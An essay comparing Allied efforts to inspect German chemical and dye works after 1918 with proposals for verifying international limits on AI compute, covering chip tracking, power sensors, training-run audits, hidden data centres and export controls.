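Lefebure published dye production figures for 1913 and 1918. *The Menace of Aerial Warfare*, an article from the socialist press, gives figures for 1929. The two sources may count dyes slightly differently, but the direction of change is clear.

| Country | 1913 (tons) | 1918 (tons) | 1929 (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 135,000 | 135,000 | 72,000 |
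| United States | 3,000 | 27,000 | 38,000 |
| Britain | 4,500 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| France | 7,500 | 18,000 | 16,000 |
| German share of the four | 90% | 66% | 51% |

The German figure for 1918 probably represents capacity rather than output, since many of the works were making war products. Even so, Lefebure's own table shows that the monopoly he called complete was already breaking up when he wrote.

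Market share is also a poor guide to war potential. German output in 1929 was little more than half what it had been in 1913. If most of the old plant was still standing, much of it must have been idle, and Germany could have used it to make gas without cutting dye production. If the firms had scrapped it or converted it to other products, the fall in output reflected a real reduction in war potential.

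Lefebure's critics could point to his ties with the dye industry. His American publisher, the Chemical Foundation, also had an interest, since it licensed seized German patents to American firms. He answered in the preface that nobody was entitled to accuse him of selfish motives without first refuting his case. This is a fair defence of his descriptions of plant, since his employment had no bearing on facts such as the number of ethylene units at BASF.

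This answer defends his policy less well. He wanted the Allies to destroy German plant built for gas and explosives. He argued that the world no longer needed it because other countries had added nearly 60,000 tons of dye capacity, and he wanted those countries to protect their new dye industries. Both measures would have helped British dye makers, and he did not seriously consider whether a cheaper policy would have made Britain as safe.

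### Spreading the industry instead of closing it

Lefebure wanted to redistribute the chemical industry rather than abolish it. He accepted that the world needed its dyes and drugs, and he knew that America had run short of German drugs during the war. Under his plan, the League would identify whichever industry was most critical to armaments at the time and prevent any one country from monopolising it. He expected other industries to become critical later, and mentioned the physicist Oliver Lodge's prediction that countries would one day use atomic energy in war.

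Ammonia was harder to deal with because Germany needed it for fertiliser. Lefebure thought a simple reading of the treaty required the Allies to destroy the ammonia plants or put them out of use, but he admitted that German farmers had a strong claim to them. He would have spared the plants if Germany proved that its agriculture needed them and used their products only for farming.

To show that the plants were too large, he estimated that Germany could make more than 400,000 tons of fixed nitrogen a year from all sources, compared with the 222,500 tons it had used in 1913. That would leave almost 180,000 tons for export or explosives. But he recognised that consumption in 1913 was a poor measure of need after a war that had exhausted the soil. His second condition would also have required somebody to track the nitrogen from the works to the farm. He did not explain how inspectors could do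 this, although he had argued that they could not keep track of a dye works.

More fundamentally, redistribution does not disarm anybody. By Lefebure's figures, the world's dye output rose from 163,000 tons in 1913 to 221,000 in 1918, so there was more capacity that could be converted to making gas, and more countries had it. He thought redistribution would bring stability because no country could attack with gas and expect its victim to have none. That might deter attacks, but it would also give an international inspectorate more factories to watch. France, Italy and the United States soon put high import duties on dyes to build up their own industries, so much of the redistribution he wanted happened through tariffs, without any League plan.

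### *Scientific Disarmament* and conversion time

In 1920, Lefebure had argued that inspection would fail because factories could switch to war production so quickly. In *Scientific Disarmament* (1931), he argued instead that the time they need to switch could help keep the peace. Colonel David Carnegie, reviewing the book in Headway (1931), a British magazine that supported the League of Nations, explained that this delay slows mobilisation and gives governments a chance to negotiate. Lefebure wanted a scientific survey of how long each industry would take to switch, because he thought that knowing about the delays would make countries feel more secure.

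The wartime cases show where a treaty based on conversion time could work. If a dye works needed six weeks to start making TNT, diplomats would have up to six weeks to respond, provided somebody noticed at the start. They would have longer if a works had to install 75 units to make mustard gas, and the construction would be visible. They would have no time if a works already made phosgene, so the treaty would have needed some other protection against it, such as a limit on stocks or on equipment for filling shells.

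Lefebure had also become more hopeful about control. According to Carnegie, he rejected the excuse that nobody could tell commercial chemicals from war chemicals. He pointed out that the Allies had forbidden Germany to make gas but refused to accept the same ban themselves because, they said, it could not be carried out. If such a ban was unworkable, the one on Germany gave little protection; otherwise, the Allies had no reason to refuse it.

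The unequal treatment gave Germans a reasonable grievance. In October 1918 Viscount Grey, a former British foreign secretary, had said that Germany must disarm first and lead the others "down the hill". Twelve years later the others had not followed Germany in giving up gas production. Because the limits applied only to Germany, a German government could hardly persuade its voters that they were a step towards general disarmament.

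The Spectator's 1931 review agreed with the book's main conclusion, that controlling the manufacture of chemical weapons was the most vital single measure of disarmament. But it said the hard part had always been finding countries willing to apply limits to themselves, not designing the limits.

### What the League's experts concluded

Diplomats had already tried several times to separate gas from the chemical industry. In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Zanders (2025) describes a committee at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 that found the production of war gases impossible to regulate, because most of them had essential industrial or commercial uses. The committee proposed allowing gas against military targets and banning it only against cities. The United States blocked this proposal, and the five powers at the conference signed a treaty banning any use of gas. The treaty never took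 effect because France did not ratify it.

In May 1925 an American delegate, Theodore Burton, raised gas at a League conference on the arms trade, according to The Trench's *Geneva Protocol at 90*. To control exports, the delegates had to distinguish poisons meant for war from those meant for industry, which Zanders explains was impossible because the compounds were the same. Small states also objected that if the conference banned the trade, countries with large chemical industries could go on making gas, while countries without them could no longer buy any. This was Lefebure's complaint about Germany, but it applied equally to Britain, France and the United States.

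The conference settled for the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war but not its production or possession. League experts repeatedly raised the problem that ordinary chemical factories could make war gases. Time's *Horrible Prospects* reported on a group that counted more than 1,000 possible gases, most of them easy for such factories to make.

In April 1927, negotiators preparing for a general disarmament conference agreed on an article against making or trading substances "intended for chemical warfare", as the Wanganui Chronicle's *Chemical Warfare* (1927) reported. The word "intended" had already made the Treaty of Versailles hard to apply.

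The conference opened in Geneva in February 1932 and soon approved the principle of banning particular kinds of weapon. In May, a special committee on chemical and bacteriological weapons issued the *Report to the General Commission* (League of Nations, 1932). A League of Nations report published in December (1932) considered three methods of supervision: finding out what factories produced, through statistics or inspection; regulating how much they produced; and determining what kind of production it was.

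In January 1933 the United Press Association summarised the findings of chemists and military and naval officers from ten countries who had studied the question. The experts called the difficulties practically insurmountable and opposed restricting chemical research, which they thought served humanity. They concluded that any country with an important chemical industry could organise gas warfare rapidly, and that statistics and factory inspections would have little practical effect, at best delaying it.

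Lefebure had written much the same in 1920, but his later book gives a reason to question the experts' conclusion, because he had come to see delay, which they treated as a poor result, as the main benefit. The value of a delay depends on how long it lasts and whether other governments find out in time to use it. The experts also claimed that soldiers needed no special training to use gas. The German army's experience suggests otherwise, since SIPRI found that training was one of the burdens that kept it from reviving its gas programme.

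Governments had economic reasons to accept the experts' view, since many were trying to revive their own chemical industries and strict supervision would have opened them to foreign inspectors. The conference's draft treaty prohibited chemicals according to their purpose and did not try to abolish the factories that could make them. The Trench points out that negotiators used the same principle in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The 1930s draft never came into force. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the remaining delegations stopped work in November 1934 without a treaty.

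## Comparison with limiting a rival's AI capacity

Governments that want to limit a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) face much the same problem as the diplomats who gave up in Geneva in 1934. An army could use the same AI data centres that companies and scientists use for ordinary work.

### Precedents for an AI treaty

The usual precedent for an AI treaty is nuclear arms control. Aaron Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear treaties in their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University compared inspection rules from 33 treaties to see what might suit AI, but the earliest treaty dates from 1959.

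Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to break an AI treaty as Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles. They argue that the Allies knew about the German violations but lacked the political will to impose consequences. This fits the early 1930s better than 1925, when the Allies delayed their withdrawal from Cologne in response to German violations. Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss German chemistry or factory inspections. The columnist George Will (2002), in a piece about Iraq titled *What arms inspections wrought*, described a defeated nation, evidently Germany, that denounced plant inspections as commercial espionage.

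Dye works are in one respect a better match for AI than reactors are, because hardly any line separated civil from military chemistry, as Bayer's phosgene shows. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes makes nonproliferation much easier, and that AI has no such line.

### Consent in place of occupation

The biggest difference is that the Allies had won a war. Their armies could shut the Rhineland works, which is largely why the managers answered questions. No one has comparable power over the United States or China.

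To limit a rival's AI capacity, a government today can offer mutual inspection or refuse to sell the rival what it needs. Mutual inspection would avoid the grievance that one-sided limits gave Germany, but a country that has consented can change its mind. A foreign inspector in a Chinese or American data centre would be in roughly the same position as the Control Commission at Leuna, with a right to enter but no troops nearby. The inspector would have less leverage than the Commission, because the Allies could threaten to occupy the Ruhr when German officials stalled.

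### What converts, and how quickly

AI companies use data centres with thousands of specialised chips to train models and then run them for users. Training adjusts billions of a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the model for users is called inference. Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia.

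Converting a data centre, like converting Bayer's phosgene plant, takes almost no time. Dodge and Hochberg note that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, without any change an inspector could see. But an army may still need months to build AI into its weapons and train people to use it, as Germany did with gas.

AI models are easier to steal than the technology at Oppau was. An American laboratory that had samples of BASF's catalyst still took years to get ammonia synthesis working. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. But building the next model still depends on researchers' tacit knowledge and a lot of computing.

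### The bottleneck in chips

Germany had three sources of ammonia, and the oxidation plants that turned it into nitric acid were in Germany. AI chip production has narrower bottlenecks, most of them outside China. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms, two South Korean and one American, dominate high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processors with data.

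Memory is currently the tightest constraint on Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then Nvidia should also get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Suppose that in 2028 Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply. It would then have 11 times that supply, about as much memory as Nvidia, but its output would still be only

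1 / 9 ≈ 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's current total computing output is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and attribute its limited growth to American export controls. The Allies never had such a means of control. They could not have stopped BASF by withholding a foreign part, because it made ammonia from air, water and German coal.

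The American controls have shifted a good deal. In May 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew a broader rule on chip exports two days before it was due to take effect. In June 2026 it told Anthropic, an American AI company, to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and Anthropic withdrew them from public release. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the letter left unclear whether it covered the models, their use or both. The Control Commission had similar trouble with "war material". (They acknowledge that Claude 4.7, itself an Anthropic model, largely wrote the part of their article that covers these events.)

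Chinese firms are also replacing foreign chips. TechNode (2026) reports that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train models on them, so Huawei's chips may not yet be a full substitute for foreign ones.

### How inspectors would check declared chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three jobs: tracking new chips, finding undeclared chips, and checking that chips at known sites comply with the rules.

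A registry would follow each new chip from the factory through packaging to a declared site. It is practical because so few factories make these chips. For checking a chip's location afterwards, Scher and Lisa Thiergart discuss two approaches in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Inspectors can go and look, or the chip can report its location electronically. In a typical electronic check, a trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal outruns light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the distance is at most

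300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km.

This is accurate enough to show that a chip has moved from a country the size of Singapore to China, but not which building it is in. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could answer from a different machine while the chip was elsewhere.

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is doing. Sensors can measure a site's electricity use, and devices on its cables can intercept the data that chips exchange. The idea is to add up the work an operator has declared and compare it with the total the site appears to have done. Take a site with 10,000 H100s, which in 30 days has 7.2 million chip-hours. If the sensors are accurate only to within 10 per cent, the operator could hide 720,000 of those hours. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, so the hidden work could amount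 to

720,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁴ operations.

MIRI's draft would ban a training run of that size. So even an error that Norris would have considered small at Leverkusen would be enough to hide a forbidden model.

Records of training runs offer a closer check. A developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code, and gives the inspector a short digital fingerprint of each saved copy. The fingerprints reveal nothing useful but make later changes detectable. The inspector then picks some intervals at random and repeats the work to see whether it leads from one saved copy to the next. If the developer has falsified 5 per cent of the intervals and the inspector repeats 60, the chance of missing every false one is

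0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

Repeating the work is harder than one would expect from the arithmetic, because AI chips do not always give the same result twice and a dishonest developer may design data to pass the test. Inspectors would also still need the power measurements, because repeating recorded work cannot reveal a run that the developer never recorded.

MIRI's draft would combine these methods with tamper-proof cameras and inspectors on site. More sensitive sites could have more automatic monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. If the treaty's technical body could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. The Allies could not have shut down Oppau without depriving farmers of fertiliser. Switching off a data centre that hospitals and banks relied on would also disrupt people's lives, but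 a government could do it in minutes and reverse it without rebuilding anything.

### What is not ready

The most detailed account of the gaps is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND and its partners. They drew on 18 expert interviews and looked at rules covering thousands of chips running for months. They think states could eventually use six largely independent methods, any of which might verify compliance on its own.

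| Method | What it could reveal | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A log of the work each chip has done | A way to check that a finished chip matches its published design |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | A way to show from this data that a site ran only what it declared |
| Power and other sensors | How much work a site has done | Reliable predictions of the power each job should use, and tamper-proof enclosures |
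| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false declarations | Little technology, but results depend on how many staff know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in a developer's account | Evidence that interviewers can catch trained liars |
| National intelligence | Any of these | A way for other countries to check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers have made substantial progress. The three methods that rely on people need much less preparation. They also most closely resemble what the Allies had in 1919, when Hartley's party questioned the German chemists.

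*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is somewhat more hopeful. It concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would require heavy investment in new equipment. It is much less hopeful about detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe.

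### Is computing easier to count than chemistry?

At a site that inspectors can enter, AI capacity is probably easier to measure than chemical capacity was. A chip has a serial number and a known maximum speed, whereas a vessel at Leverkusen could make either dye or war gas, and inspectors could only estimate its output.

Counting from outside is much less exact. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an Epoch AI study of a site in Inner Mongolia, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought satellite photographs and counted the cooling units on each building. They estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. By their estimate, three working buildings hold about 105,000 of one chip, each equal to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of an older model, or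 roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents in total.

Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Horinger's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000, almost a factor of four. Norris's apparatus check on diphosgene gave a range of little more than a factor of two, but he had walked through the plant, while Epoch AI did not have to send anyone to China. Epoch AI's estimate is still precise enough to settle some questions. Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and would be far smaller even at the top of the range.

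Hidden sites are a harder problem. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but have located only 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings. Excluding chips that somebody could probably trace, about a million remain unaccounted for.

Whether this matters depends on the limit a treaty sets. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. The times below assume that each H100 runs at 40 per cent of its top speed.

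| H100s at a hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 790 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Unusually large cooling plant for the building |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days | Difficult to conceal |

Under the higher limit, inspectors could ignore almost every site too small to find, but under the lower one they would have to find sites with 1,000 chips, which satellites mostly miss. An automatic classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their 10,000-chip boundary rests on this single analysis, and that a government trying to hide a site might conceal one several times larger.

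Inefficient chips would make a site easier to find because they draw more power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists the Horinger site at 170 megawatts of power for computing, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume for Nvidia's chips. At 2.1 kilowatts each, a Huawei site would reach 10 megawatts with fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. Better chips will gradually remove this advantage.

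### Falling costs and spreading methods

The case against any fixed limit is that the same results take less money and hardware every year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, one of the company's cheaper models did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

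If the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability fell as fast, a training run that needed 100,000 H100s would need about 7,700 a year later and 590 after two years. It would go from difficult to hide to almost undetectable before most treaties could come into force.

That is close to a worst case. The 13-fold figure measures the falling cost of running models, not training them, and some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and from companies no longer charging extra for a new ability. The decline also slows to about fivefold a year once a given level of ability is two years old. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets lower estimates than an earlier Epoch AI study, partly because it counts the extra text that newer models generate while working through a problem. That criticism applies less to Roodman and Bye, who measured the cost per question.

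Even a much slower fall would be fast by the standards of the ammonia industry. Casale's process did not spread widely until about a decade after Oppau opened, and each factory needed high-pressure steel and people who could run the plant. AI methods spread through published papers and models that anyone can download.

The two arguments therefore apply to different kinds of limit. Inspectors could probably verify a ban on the largest training runs for some years, because those runs need sites that satellites can see. A treaty meant to deny a rival a particular ability would need a lower limit each year, and would soon require searches of ordinary buildings. Lefebure foresaw much the same burden for inspectors of dye works.

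### Keeping secrets from rival inspectors

Employees of the chemical company Brunner, Mond went to Oppau as official visitors and came home to build a competing plant. American and Chinese AI inspectors would work for governments whose companies compete just as directly, and an AI developer's data, code and weights are worth far more than sketches of plant equipment such as a washing tower.

A program can examine an AI developer's private data and report only an agreed answer, such as whether a training run stayed under the limit. Hartley's party had no comparable way to learn how much phosgene BASF made without learning anything else, so it needed its promise about commercial secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the British government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected the code together and then ran it on data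 that none of them had to reveal. Most developers normally let evaluators question a model but not examine its weights or training data.

The demonstration relied on confidential computing, a commercial technology that protects data inside a chip while the chip processes it. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to withstand a determined American or Chinese attack. His alternative is a neutral data centre that both sides guard. A developer would record fingerprints of its work along the way, then bring the data to the centre, where agreed programs would check that it matched the fingerprints and obeyed the rules.

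The tests must stay secret too, because a developer who knew them could prepare a model to pass, and because they may contain dangerous information, for example about biological weapons. Nobody has yet built a neutral data centre of this kind, and each side would have to trust chips that the other side or its ally might have designed.

Human inspectors would still remember some of what they saw. An engineer who spends months in a laboratory learns which approaches its staff have abandoned, and that knowledge can save a competitor a great deal of work. The proposals protect data better than they protect this kind of knowledge.

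### Computing abroad

The German army tested gas at Tomka because the Control Commission had no powers in the Soviet Union. Chinese companies can also work beyond the reach of controls by renting chips abroad, and they don't have to send anyone there. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, cites a South China Morning Post report that China gets the equivalent of 1 million H100s this way in 2026 and could have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity at Horinger.

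The Allies had little influence over Moscow, but Washington can put pressure on the owners of many of the rented chips, which are American designs in countries that do business with the United States. However, of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, only MIRI's draft treaty would restrict access to cloud computing for countries outside the agreement.

### How long a coalition holds

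The Allies were quarrelling over German disarmament within months after the treaty took effect, and their inspectors left after seven years. Limits on AI chips need the cooperation of at least the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, each of which has companies that want to sell more.

Later efforts to limit rivals' technology have a better record than Versailles alone would suggest. Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, traces today's chip controls to CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted sales of computers and other technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom's members faced a common military threat, and the Soviet Union was a much smaller customer than China is now. Lewis, in *H200*, however, argues that American export controls since the 1980s have often backfired by hurting American firms and underestimating other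 countries' ability to develop their own technology.

According to Dodge and Hochberg, estimates of how long the chip bottlenecks will last range from five to ten years, and they think strict controls could make them last ten. Selling chips to China could shorten that period. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. France was in a similar position in 1919, when it was responsible for disarming Germany but also wanted to do business with BASF.

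Koopmanschap and Barten do not say what governments should do when they catch a violation. In 1925 the Allies could respond by keeping their troops in Cologne. The United States could cut off China's access to chips, memory and cloud computing, but this threat will weaken as China develops its own.
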